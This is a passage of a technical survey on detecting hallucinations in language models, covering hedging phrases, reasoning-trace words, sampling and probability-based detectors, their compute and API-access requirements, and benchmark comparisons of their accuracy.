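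The comparison with token probabilities may also overstate how well hedging does. The token score covered the whole reply, including the explanation, so it mixed doubt about the answer with doubt about wording. Terranova and colleagues instead used only the probability of the chosen answer letter on multiple-choice questions. In tests of 23 versions of open models, this score was better calibrated than hedging and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

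The judge's ratings may also reflect its own knowledge. The judge, Llama 4 Maverick, was given the question and the explanation, and it answered 79% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly itself. It was instructed to rate only how certain the answer sounded, but a mistake in the explanation could still have influenced the rating.

Hedging words were better at identifying wrong answers in mathematics, biology, health and physics, where their AUROC was over 10% higher on average than in law, philosophy, history and psychology. A question about when a bridge opened is closer to the second group, where the answer depends on remembering a fact.

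### Hedging without a request

Models hedge much less when the prompt does not ask them to. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), they hedged in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones, and the AUROC for detecting wrong answers from hedging was only 0.56. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged answers.

The AUROC is low mainly because hedges are rare. In a random pair of one wrong and one right answer, the chance that neither contains a hedge is 0.753 × 0.889, or about two in three. A detector that only looks for hedges scores these pairs as ties.

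Models in *Wrong with Confidence* hedged wrong answers only slightly more often when the question left out necessary context. When they answered such questions, they had to guess what the user meant, and they were wrong 52.0% of the time. They hedged 27.3% of these wrong answers, compared with 22.3% of wrong answers to clear questions. Only 27 of 471 answers first stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context.

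Ulmer and colleagues describe an even larger gap in a March 2025 test by the *Columbia Journalism Review*, which asked chatbots to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time but hedged only 7.5% of its responses. Even if every hedged response had been wrong, a word list would have caught only about 11% of the errors.

### The same word in a different task

"Probably" can mean different things in different tasks, even when models are instructed to hedge. Liu and Cohan studied this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. They instructed the models to hedge precisely, with at most one hedge per sentence.

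The study defines a marker's internal confidence as the average consistency of the sentences that contain it. It measures consistency much as SelfCheckGPT does with prompting, using 20 further replies, but counts agreement instead of disagreement. If "I think the bridge opened in 1931" had a consistency of 0.6, that score would go into the average for "I think". The study therefore tests whether markers match the model's own consistency, not whether its answers are true.

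The table shows the averages for Qwen3 32B. PopQA includes many questions about little-known people and works, SimpleQA has difficult factual questions, HaluEval has questions about whether a response contains a hallucination, and SciQ has science exam questions.

| Marker | PopQA | SimpleQA | HaluEval | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| probably | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| likely | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
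| might | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| possibly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

Qwen3's answers with "possibly" on SciQ were far more consistent than its answers with "probably" on SimpleQA. A fixed phrase table that treats "possibly" as the weaker word would put the two sets of answers in the wrong order. The mismatch between wording and consistency can be larger in individual sentences. Qwen3 wrote that it was "uncertain" that Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade, but its consistency on that claim was 1.00.

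Liu and Cohan also ranked the markers by internal confidence on each dataset and computed the average correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the order was always the same. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlation was 0.86 when "no hedge" counted as a marker, but 0.39 without the unhedged sentences. Excluding those sentences lowered the correlation for 11 of the 13 models, including GPT-5, where it fell from 0.83 to 0.33. Much of the apparent consistency therefore came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. Larger models in the same family used markers more consistently across tasks, but did not distinguish more clearly between markers.

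Hedging phrases are also an unstable guide to whether an answer is correct. Liu and colleagues learned a confidence value for each phrase and tested these values on seven models and seven datasets. The average calibration error was 8.2 percentage points on new questions from the same dataset and 17.7 on questions from a different one. When models stated their confidence as a number, which requires no calibration set, the error was 16.6 points. Learned values are therefore useful mainly when the calibration questions closely resemble those that users will ask.

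The learned values also tended to be higher on datasets where the model was more accurate overall, with an average correlation of 0.76. A phrase table built on easy questions will therefore tend to overestimate the chance that answers to hard questions are correct.

### How both findings can be true

A detector can get a fair AUROC without distinguishing degrees of doubt, so the results of Tao and colleagues and those of Liu and Cohan can both be right, though they seem to conflict. Suppose a model hedges 60% of its wrong answers and 15% of its right ones, and a program checks only whether an answer contains a hedge. Its AUROC is 0.5 + (0.60 − 0.15)/2, or about 0.73, which is similar to many of the scores on MMLU-Pro. The AUROC would be the same even if the model used "probably" and "possibly" interchangeably.

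The AUROC tests also used a single benchmark. If answers with every marker are more consistent on science exams than on obscure trivia, the ranking of answers within each set doesn't change, but the difference causes problems for a service that applies one cut-off to both kinds of question.

The two studies also compare markers with different things, one with the model's consistency and the other with whether its answers are correct. If a model repeats the same misconception every time but adds "possibly", the hedge is a poor guide to its consistency but a useful warning that the answer may be false. For a hallucination detector, AUROC against correctness is the more relevant measure. The findings on consistency are a reason not to treat a hedge as a precise probability and not to assume that a cut-off will work on a new task.

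### Expressed doubt and internal doubt

Before these tests, researchers had already studied the gap between how sure a model sounds and how consistent its answers are. In 2024, Yona, Aharoni and Geva found that leading models usually sounded confident even when they were internally uncertain. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) still describes this as an open problem. It calls a model's uncertainty faithful when the model's words match its internal confidence, which the paper describes in terms of how likely the model is to give a conflicting answer if asked again.

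Liu and Cohan give the usual formula for a single sentence:

Faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − consistency|

The bridge answer is false with or without a hedge, but hedging raises its faithfulness score. The plain answer has a decisiveness of 1 and a consistency of 0.6, so its faithfulness is 0.6. Adding "I think", rated 0.8 for decisiveness, raises faithfulness to 0.8. Adding "probably" instead, which the judge rates 0.68 on average, raises it to 0.92.

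If the model gave 1931 every time, the plain answer would have a faithfulness of 1, and adding a hedge would lower it. Yona and colleagues call consistent errors like this "honest mistakes" and argue that only more knowledge can correct them. They also warn that a model that hedges every answer gives users no information about any particular one.

Experiments on models' internals suggest that hedging is partly separate from semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's sampled answers vary in meaning. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) showed that strengthening a model's activations along a single direction made it hedge more, and weakening them made it hedge less, in all three open models tested. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between hedging and semantic entropy was 0.59 on TriviaQA but only 0.05 on PopQA.

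Hedging can still help detect wrong answers, even though it matches semantic entropy only weakly. Ji and colleagues compared the two as detectors on three models and three sets of questions, and hedging had the higher AUROC in five of the nine combinations. On PopQA with Qwen2.5 7B, hedging scored 0.76 and semantic entropy scored 0.53. With Llama 3.1 8B, however, semantic entropy scored higher on all three sets. The hedging score was an average over several samples, so it required repeated sampling, as semantic entropy does.

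### Prompts, training and conversation

Prompts and training affect how much a model hedges, so they also affect the detector. Liu and Cohan told four models that they had excellent awareness of their own uncertainty. Earlier work had found that this kind of prompt brings hedging closer to how people read it, but it made the markers harder to tell apart by internal confidence in all four models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the relative spread of the markers' values fell from 0.29 to 0.13. A prompt that makes answers sound more appropriate to readers can therefore make hedging phrases less useful to a detector that scores answers with a phrase table.

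Training a model as an assistant has mixed effects on calibration. Kadavath and colleagues found that it can make the model's probabilities too extreme. In tests by Terranova and colleagues, it worsened the calibration of token probabilities and sampling but improved that of hedges and stated numbers. A likely reason for the improvement is that a model must be able to follow instructions to express doubt on request, and models without this training often can't.

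Reasoning before answering also helped in the tests by Tao and colleagues. When Qwen3 32B used its reasoning mode, the calibration error of its hedges fell from 0.218 to 0.092, but their AUROC rose only from 0.705 to 0.726. As with GPT-4 on school mathematics, much of the improvement in calibration probably came from better answers, since accuracy rose from 69.7% to 84.1%.

Ji and colleagues adjusted model activations so that hedging followed semantic entropy more closely. On Llama 3.1 8B, the share of answers that were confidently wrong fell from 32.4% to 22.3%. Correct answers fell from 48.5% to 46.4%, and refusals rose from 19.1% to 27.9%. The method needs white-box access.

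People hedge to be polite as well as to express doubt, and Ulmer and colleagues found that context and subject strongly influenced which markers five commercial models used. In some cases the markers matched correctness perfectly, while in others the models worded wrong answers more confidently than right ones. Anyone using markers should therefore check them again after changing the prompt, the model or the type of conversation.

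### Hedging in other languages

A phrase table for English cannot simply be translated, because speakers of different languages judge confidence differently. Terranova and colleagues collected 80 answers in each of seven languages, worded with different levels of confidence, and had native speakers judge how sure each one sounded. Compared with speakers of the other languages, Italian and Hindi speakers assigned more confidence to the most doubtful expressions, and Japanese speakers assigned less to the most confident ones.

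The researchers therefore represent each expression as a range of probabilities instead of a single number. For a new expression, a program finds the most similar expressions that people have rated and averages their values. The program's estimates of mean confidence were off by 0.075 on average, compared with 0.183 for a language model trained to do the same task.

On multiple-choice questions, hedges were better calibrated than stated numbers but worse than token probabilities or agreement between samples. When models wrote their own answers, hedges and token probabilities were both poorly calibrated, with calibration errors of 0.490 and 0.537 respectively. Averaged over all the methods tested, confidence was best calibrated in English, though the difference from French was not statistically significant. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

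### "Wait" in reasoning traces

Some words in a reasoning model's chain of thought may also indicate that its answer is more likely to be wrong. In *Oops, Wait* (2026), Hwang, Heo and colleagues measured the probability of different words at the start of each new paragraph of reasoning. For a 32-billion-parameter model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, "wait" had an average probability of 25.8% when the final answer was wrong and 15.4% when it was right. For "alternatively", the averages were 9.0% and 3.7%. "Therefore" was more likely in reasoning that led to a right answer.

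Which words indicate a right or wrong answer depends on how the model was trained. The lists of these words were nearly the same for three sizes of model with the same training, but differed between models of the same size with different training. Even "the" at the start of a paragraph was a sign of a right answer in the DeepSeek-based model and of a wrong one in QwQ-32B. A word list for reasoning traces therefore needs testing on each family of models.

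The differences are also averages over many problems, and Hwang and colleagues do not claim that the words cause errors or successes. Hard problems may lead to both more second thoughts and more mistakes. "Wait" can also have different uses within one trace. It often introduces a change of approach before the model settles on an answer, and usually introduces another check of that answer afterwards. A program that only counts "wait" would treat both uses as equal signs of doubt.

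## What does each detector need, and which can run on a closed model?

Most detectors need something besides the text of one answer, such as more answers, token probabilities or a second model. People can use a closed model only through a company's interface, which may not provide all of these.

### Counting the calls

The table shows how much work each detector needs to score a short answer, such as "The bridge opened in 1931", excluding the work of writing the answer. Where the work depends on the number of samples, the first figure is for five samples and the second is for ten. Each comparison is between two texts.

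| Detector | Further answers | Other calls to a language model | Comparisons | Auxiliary model | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, discrete | 5 / 10 | 0 | 4–10 / 9–45 | Entailment | Text |
| Semantic entropy, full | 5 / 10 | 0 | 4–10 / 9–45 | Entailment | Token probabilities |
| Degree, eccentricity, eigenvalue measure | 5 / 10 | 0 | 10 / 45 | Entailment | Text |
| Lexical similarity | 5 / 10 | 0 | 10 / 45 | None | Text |
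| SelfCheckGPT, entailment | 5 / 10 | 0 | 5 / 10 | Entailment | Text |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompting | 5 / 10 | 5 / 10 | 0 | None | Text |
| Sequence probability, perplexity | 0 | 0 | 0 | None | Token probabilities |
| TokenSAR | 0 | 0 | 5 | Sentence similarity | Token probabilities |
| MARS | 0 | 0 | 0 | Phrase importance | Token probabilities |
| CCP | 0 | 0 | up to 27 | Entailment | Token probabilities and alternatives |
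| P(True) | 0 | 1 | 0 | None | Token probabilities |
| P(True) with samples | 5 / 10 | 1 | 0 | None | Token probabilities |
| Share of "True" replies | 0 | 5 / 10 | 0 | None | Text |
| Verbalized confidence | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 | None | Text |
| Hedging, word list or phrase table | 0 | 0 | 0 | None | Text |
| Hedging, decisiveness judge | 0 | 1 | 0 | None | Text |

The range for semantic entropy is wide because the number of comparisons depends on how many groups the samples form. Ten samples need nine comparisons if they all agree and 45 if they all differ. Each comparison takes up to two runs of the entailment model, one in each direction. The five bridge samples need five comparisons. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025), which accompanies the uqlm software toolkit, groups the main answer with the samples, which raises the maximum for ten samples from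 45 to 55.

CCP needs 27 comparisons because it uses nine alternatives to each of "bridge", "opened" and "1931". TokenSAR needs five because it deletes each of the five words in turn.

Generating further answers usually takes the most compute, because the large model has to write each one, while an entailment model can be thousands of times smaller. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Semantic Entropy Probes* that drawing five to ten samples multiplies the compute needed for an answer by five to ten. Scores such as perplexity need almost no extra compute, since they only require arithmetic on probabilities the model has already produced.

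To check an eight-sentence passage against ten samples, SelfCheckGPT needs 80 entailment runs, or 80 calls to a language model in the prompting version. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) rates the computation of 15 of 16 sampling methods as "medium", including semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT. That rating is too coarse for planning a budget, because semantic entropy with a small entailment model needs none of the 80 language model calls that SelfCheckGPT's prompting version makes.

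### What commercial interfaces return

In late 2026, whether a closed model returns token probabilities depends largely on whether it reasons before answering. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, does not return logprobs or accept custom values for temperature or top_p, a setting that restricts sampling to the most probable tokens.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide from late October 2026 or later, requires developers to leave out all of these settings for any model in the GPT-6 family unless they turn reasoning off. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so they never accept these settings. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can answer without reasoning, and the rule implies that they then accept a temperature and return logprobs.

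Anthropic restricts sampling settings whether or not the model reasons. Any temperature other than the default causes an error in Claude Opus 5, as it already did in Opus 4.7, according to Anthropic's guide to moving to Opus 5, which dates from August 2026 or later. Tao and colleagues had no token probabilities for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in their 2025 tests, and Anthropic does not list token probabilities among the changes between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

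| Model | Date of documentation | Token probabilities | Custom temperature | Reasoning text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | No | No | Hidden |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Late October 2026 or later | No | No | Hidden |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Late October 2026 or later | With reasoning off | With reasoning off | Hidden |
| Claude Opus 5 | August 2026 or later | None listed | No | Summary on request |

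Computing perplexity, TokenSAR, MARS, CCP, the full version of semantic entropy or the usual P(True) from a model's own output requires token probabilities. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and, as far as Anthropic's documentation shows, Claude Opus 5 don't provide them. Discrete semantic entropy, SelfCheckGPT, the network measures, lexical similarity, verbalized confidence and hedging detectors can still run on all three.

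Where OpenAI returns probabilities, it now gives them for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, according to *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its interfaces. The old limit of five was too low for CCP, which uses ten. However, these probabilities describe the model without reasoning. If users receive answers written after reasoning, the detector would measure the model's doubt under a different setting from the one that produced those answers.

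A fixed temperature is less of a problem, because sampling detectors can use the default as long as the answers vary. But developers can't raise the temperature when the samples barely differ, or lower it to get a stable main answer, as Farquhar and colleagues did. OpenAI has also deprecated the seed setting, which made repeated requests more likely to return the same result, so a score may change between runs.

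Detectors that count words such as "wait" in the chain of thought cannot run on models that hide their reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* says that its API does not show reasoning tokens, although customers pay for them. Claude Opus 5 omits its thinking by default and provides a summary on request. A summary may leave out the words that the detector counts, and it cannot provide the probabilities of those words, which Hwang and colleagues also measured.

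Some interfaces ignore an unsupported setting instead of rejecting it. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, ignores a temperature sent to Claude Sonnet 5, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. A program could therefore request a main answer at temperature 0 and samples at temperature 1 and get all of them at the default temperature, with no error message. One user found that GPT-5.1 accepted a request for alternative tokens but returned no probabilities unless a second setting was present, according to *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum.

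It is safest to send a test request and inspect the reply before choosing a detector. This applies to Google's Gemini models and to GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026 without mentioning logprobs or temperature in the changelog. The check needs repeating when the model changes. OpenAI replaced the model behind "chat-latest" on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, and a cut-off chosen for one model may not suit the next.

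### One method, several levels of access

Lists of black-box detectors can disagree because they cover different versions of the same method. Wang and Zhang class semantic entropy as black-box, but Li and colleagues do not. Bouchard and Chauhan class the discrete version as black-box. The table lists the versions separately.

| Method | Text only | Token probabilities | Internal activations or attention |
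|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Count the samples in each group | Add up the probabilities in each group | Predict the score with a probe |
| Bayesian estimate of semantic entropy | Use the counts | Use the counts and the probabilities | – |
| P(True) | Count "True" replies | Read the probability of "True" | – |
| Scores for single words | Score the text with an open substitute model | Use the model's own probabilities | Add attention weights, as RAUQ does |

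Black-box detectors often use probabilities too, which may cause confusion. For example, the degree of an answer can depend on an entailment model's probability that one sample implies another. Wang and Zhang explain that this auxiliary model only reads the samples, so it needs no access to the internals of the model that wrote them.

A single setting can also change the level of access. The usual P(True) should run on GPT-6.1 Terra, but only with reasoning off. Wang and Zhang describe commercial interfaces as hiding these internal signals, which is true of GPT-6 Astra but not of the whole GPT-6 family.

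### Counting instead of reading probabilities

Replacing probabilities with counts makes scores coarser. Five samples can split into groups in only seven ways, while ten can split in 42, so doubling the sample removes many ties between questions. But Kossen and colleagues note that counting also avoids the problem of comparing probabilities for answers of different lengths.

Farquhar and colleagues lost little accuracy when they counted ten sampled answers instead of using the model's probabilities, but the loss is probably larger with very few samples. For example, if two sampled answers agree, their count is the same whether the model gave that answer a probability of 0.5 or 0.99.

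Repeated sampling can also estimate a missing probability. If someone asks for the year alone, the share of replies that give 1931 estimates the model's probability for that year. This estimate has the same kind of sampling error as the share of "True" replies. Rare alternatives are easy to miss, since a year with a probability of 0.02 has an 82% chance of not appearing in ten replies.

Repeated sampling does not work for estimating the probability of a long text. If an answer has 50 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.8, the whole sequence has a probability of about 0.000014, so the same wording would appear about once in 70,000 samples. Sampling can therefore replace the probability of a short answer or of "True", but not the token-by-token scores that MARS and CCP use on longer answers.

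OpenAI's Decisions API, generally available since 22 October 2026 with the decision model GPT-6 Luna, is another partial substitute for P(True). If GPT-6 Luna also wrote the answer, its probability that the answer is true comes close to P(True), but if GPT-6 Astra wrote it, the score is a different model's judgement. One request can hold up to 400 questions, so the 80 checks that SelfCheckGPT makes on a long passage could fit in one.

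### Scoring the text with an open model

Users can also get token probabilities from an open substitute model on their own computer, like the proxy models that Zhang and colleagues used. The substitute only reads the closed model's finished answer, so it can process it in one pass. It also supplies the alternative tokens that CCP needs.

How well this works depends on what the substitute has learned. Suppose the closed model gave 1931 a probability of 0.55. A substitute that has learned that the bridge opened in 1928 might give 1931 only 0.03, and the detector would rightly flag the answer. A substitute that has learned nothing about the bridge might give 0.03 to every plausible year, so the detector would also flag the correct answer, 1928. If the substitute has learned the same mistake as the closed model, it could give 1931 a probability of 0.95, and the detector would miss the error.

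A substitute less capable than the closed model is likely to cause many false alarms on obscure facts, because it will assign low probability to some true statements. It may also assign low probability to the closed model's wording, which makes corrections such as CCP and MARS more important than when a model scores its own text. Tests by Yeh and colleagues showed that using a larger substitute does not reliably fix these problems.

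An open model can't stand in for a closed one just because the same developer made both. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes an open model whose full reasoning users can read, unlike that of OpenAI's hosted models. Someone could count how often "wait" appears in that reasoning or inspect the model's activations, but the results would be direct evidence only about answers that gpt-oss wrote.

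### Fewer samples through Bayesian estimation

Sampling works on nearly every closed model, so the number of samples a detector needs often decides whether it is practical. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) reduces that number with a Bayesian estimate of semantic entropy. Discrete semantic entropy treats the share of samples with each meaning as the model's actual probability of producing that meaning. The Bayesian method instead considers many possible sets of probabilities, gives more weight to those that fit the samples, and averages their entropies.

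If the number of possible meanings is known, the version that uses only counts has an exact formula:

Expected entropy = ψ(1 + Kα + N) − Σ [(α + c) / (Kα + N)] × ψ(α + c + 1)

N is the number of samples, K is the number of possible meanings, and c is the number of samples with a given meaning. The sum covers all K meanings, including those that appear in no sample. α sets the strength of the starting assumption that no meaning is favored, and ψ is the digamma function, which behaves much like a logarithm.

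For the bridge, the counts are 3, 1 and 1. With α = 1 and only three possible years, the expected entropy is 0.93 nats, close to the 0.95 from simple counting. With five possible years, two of which have not appeared, the expected entropy rises to 1.30. In practice nobody knows the number of possible meanings, K, so Ciosek and colleagues average over different values of K, weighted by how often each occurred in a small separate set of questions.

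The Bayesian estimate also takes into account how many samples agree, while simple counting gives zero whenever they all do. With three possible meanings and α = 1, the Bayesian estimate is 0.63 nats after five matching answers and 0.47 after ten. A program can measure the uncertainty in this estimate and stop sampling once it is low enough, so it draws more samples for hard questions than for easy ones.

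The method of Ciosek and colleagues needed 41% fewer samples on average than that of Farquhar and colleagues to reach the same AUROC, or about six samples instead of ten. This reduces the maximum number of comparisons between samples from 45 to 15.

Their full method also uses the probability of each sampled answer. The probability of a meaning is at least the sum of the probabilities of its different wordings sampled so far. If the first sample is "1931" with a probability of 0.95, all other years together have a probability of at most 0.05. With three possible meanings, the entropy then cannot exceed 0.23 nats, so even one sample is informative.

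Ciosek and colleagues say this use of probabilities is key to their good results, so the saving may be smaller on a model that doesn't provide them. With one sample and no probabilities, the method can't detect hallucinations, because the count is one for every question and every question gets the same score.

### Paying less for each sample

Reasoning makes sampling much more expensive because the model reasons again for every sample. Anthropic charges $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5 and counts thinking as output even when the customer cannot read it. Ten samples of a ten-token answer cost $0.0025 without thinking, but about $0.13 if the model also uses 500 thinking tokens each time.

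Developers can turn thinking off on Claude Opus 5 at all but the two highest effort levels. If they turn it off only for the samples, the samples no longer show how the model behaves when writing the answer users see. A model that gets a calculation right every time with thinking might get it wrong half the time without it, and the detector would then flag correct answers.

OpenAI notes that its newer models also do not return several answers to one request, so ten samples require ten requests, and the customer pays for the prompt each time. This matters when the prompt includes a long document. At the launch prices of GPT-6.1 Sol, sending 10,000 tokens ten times costs $0.20. Prompt caching, which stores a prompt that several requests share, reduces this to about $0.034 if the first request stores the document and the other nine reuse it. Short questions may not qualify for caching. Claude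 Opus 5, for example, caches only prompts of at least 512 tokens.

Checks cost even less if they can wait. On 17 November 2026, OpenAI began testing a 30% discount on requests it may take up to two hours to complete, and a 40% discount on those it may take up to eight. This could suit someone checking an archive of old answers, but the delay is too long for a live conversation.

### Semantic entropy probes

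On open models, a probe can avoid repeated sampling altogether once somebody has trained it. Kossen and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict from a model's activations whether the semantic entropy of a question would be high or low. The training has four steps:

1. Have the model answer each training question once, and save its activations at one layer and one token.
2. Sample ten more answers at a temperature of 1 and compute their discrete semantic entropy.
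3. Find the cut-off that best divides the entropies into a low group and a high group.
4. Fit a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, that predicts the group from the activations.

No step requires knowing the correct answers to the training questions, so any suitable set of questions will do. Kossen and colleagues tried probes on activations from the end of the model's answer and from the end of the question. Probes that use the end of the question can estimate the uncertainty before the model starts to answer.

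The probe needs most of its computation at the start. With 2,000 training questions, for example, the model has to write 22,000 answers. Sampling ten answers for each user's question would reach the same total after 2,200 questions, and beyond that point the probe takes less computation.

Kossen and colleagues tested the probes on several open models, including the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. On kinds of question that were not in the training data, the probes detected wrong answers better than classifiers trained directly on whether answers were correct. They did not detect them as well as methods that draw samples for every question, which need about ten times as much computation.

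OpenAI and Anthropic don't let customers read the activations of their closed models, so customers cannot use these probes on them. A customer could probe an open model instead, but the probe would predict how much the open model's answers vary, and the closed model's answers may vary by a different amount.

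## Which detector does best when all are tested alike?

Results from the papers that introduced these detectors don't show which one is most accurate, because each paper used its own models, questions and labels. Three comparisons from 2026 each tested many detectors under a single protocol, and none found a detector that was best everywhere. On recent open models, self-evaluation and perplexity had the best average results among detectors that need no training. On older models, claim-conditioned probability (CCP) was among the most dependable.

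### Sixteen detectors on the same answers

*OpenHalDet*, released by Li and colleagues in June 2026, tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets and four main models: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B. The tasks range from trivia and mathematics to programming and tool use, in which a model must choose a software tool and write the exact command for it. Each model wrote a main answer and five samples at a temperature of 1, and every detector scored the same main answers. GPT-4o-mini compared these with reference answers and labelled them correct, hallucinated or abstaining, and the researchers left out the abstentions.

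The table gives the AUROC averaged over the four models. Question answering covers eight datasets, mathematics two, and summarization and tool use one each.

| Detector | Question answering | Mathematics | Summarization | Tool use | All 17 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
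| SelfCheckGPT, entailment | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| SentSAR | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Perplexity | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Trained classifier (SAPLMA) | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

Self-evaluation here is a variant of P(True). The model sees the question and its own answer, and must end its reply with "Correct" or "Incorrect". The score comes from the probability of that verdict, or from the verdict alone if the probability is missing.

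The classifier in the last row reads the model's activations and was trained on labelled answers to questions from the same dataset. No other detector in the table had labelled answers to learn from. Its lead shows how well a detector can do with both labels and white-box access, but white-box access alone does not guarantee a higher score. On Llama 3.2 3B, the white-box detectors averaged 0.659, the grey-box ones 0.665 and the black-box ones 0.661.

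The best untrained detector varied by model. Perplexity had the highest average on Llama 3.1 8B (0.732), the BERTScore version of SelfCheckGPT on Llama 3.2 3B (0.693), and self-evaluation on both Qwen models (0.718 and 0.706). Verbalized confidence averaged only 0.580 on Llama 3.2 3B, where lexical similarity and the two versions of SelfCheckGPT scored between 0.679 and 0.693.

Self-evaluation's clearest win was on question answering with Qwen3 8B, where it scored 0.769 and perplexity, the next best untrained detector, scored 0.666. Part of that lead comes from HotpotQA, where self-evaluation scored 0.969 on what looks like a very small test. Every detector's AUROC there is a multiple of 1/128, as it would be with 64 pairs of a wrong and a right answer and ties counted as half. Eight answers of each kind are enough to make 64 pairs. Without HotpotQA, self-evaluation still leads, averaging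 0.740 to perplexity's 0.686.

Small test sets also make other scores uncertain. On Llama 3.2 3B, the entailment version of SelfCheckGPT scored 0.700 on 200 summaries, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.627 to 0.768. One of the two programming sets had only 33 answers, and some of its intervals are more than 0.4 wide.

The lowest scores also look better than they are. Li and colleagues used the test data to decide whether a high or a low score from each detector signals hallucination, so a detector that ranks answers backwards, with an AUROC of 0.42, is reported as 0.58. This rule raises the average AUROC of even random scores above 0.5, to about 0.53 for 200 summaries, half of them hallucinated. Verbalized confidence, semantic entropy and SentSAR therefore did no better on summaries than random scores would have.

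### Accuracy for the time spent

Li and colleagues also timed the detectors on up to 100 questions from each of four datasets, using Llama 3.2 3B on a single graphics processor.

| Detector | Seconds per 100 questions | Extra tokens the model writes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4.5 | 0 |
| Verbalized confidence | 10.9 | 3 |
| Self-evaluation | 173.9 | 68 |
| Lexical similarity | 435.3 | 224 |
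| SelfCheckGPT, entailment | 441.1 | 224 |
| Semantic entropy | 443.8 | 224 |
| SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore | 444.0 | 224 |

Generating the samples took up nearly all of the sampling methods' running time. Comparing the samples took at most about a tenth of a second per answer. Self-evaluation was slow for a method that makes one extra call, because the model usually wrote some text before its verdict.

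On this model, the BERTScore version of SelfCheckGPT averaged 0.693 over all 17 datasets, compared with 0.664 for perplexity, but took about 100 times as long. That ratio would change with other hardware, or if a service needed the samples anyway. Sampling was more competitive on reasoning and programming than on ordinary questions.

### Forty-six scores on older models

Agnimo and colleagues compared more detectors on fewer and older models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B. Their four tasks test different kinds of hallucination:

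- **Supplied document:** summaries, answers and descriptions that should be based on a given text. People marked every unsupported passage.
- **Short facts:** questions written from Wikipedia pages, which the model answers from memory.
- **Long answers:** Wikipedia-style texts, scored on the share of claims that Wikipedia supports and on whether there are 32 supported claims. A combined score below 0.5 counts as an error.
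- **Invented things:** questions about things that do not exist, where the model should say so.

Each task had about 2,000 test prompts, and the sampling methods used ten samples. Llama 3.1 70B judged the answers on the last three tasks. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the three models. Eccentricity here measures how much the samples contradict one another.

| Score | Supplied document | Short facts | Long answers | Invented things |
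|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length alone | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Sequence probability | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Perplexity | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| CCP | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| CocoaMSP | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Number of groups | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Eccentricity | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| P(True) | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

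Agnimo and colleagues conclude that CCP and CocoaMSP offer the best balance between a high average and a stable rank. CocoaMSP combines the probability of the answer with the consistency of the samples:

CocoaMSP = −ln P(answer) × average dissimilarity between answers

For the bridge answer, −ln 0.104 is 2.26. If the dissimilarity between two samples is 0 when they give the same year and 1 otherwise, it averages 0.56 over the five samples, so the score is 2.26 × 0.56, or 1.27. An improbable wording therefore adds little when the samples agree. If all five said 1931, the score would be zero no matter how improbable the answer was.

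The best scores for long answers look weak partly because the task is hard. For comparison, the researchers ran AlignScore, a model trained to check whether one text supports another. Even when given the relevant Wikipedia page, it scored only 0.67 on long answers, compared with 0.65 for the best detectors. On short facts, when given the correct answer, it scored 0.90, well above any detector.

Some detectors did badly in almost every test. Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual an answer's activations are, finished among the bottom five in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model. Agnimo and colleagues suggest that hallucinated answers may not have unusual activations, because the model writes them in the same way as its other answers.

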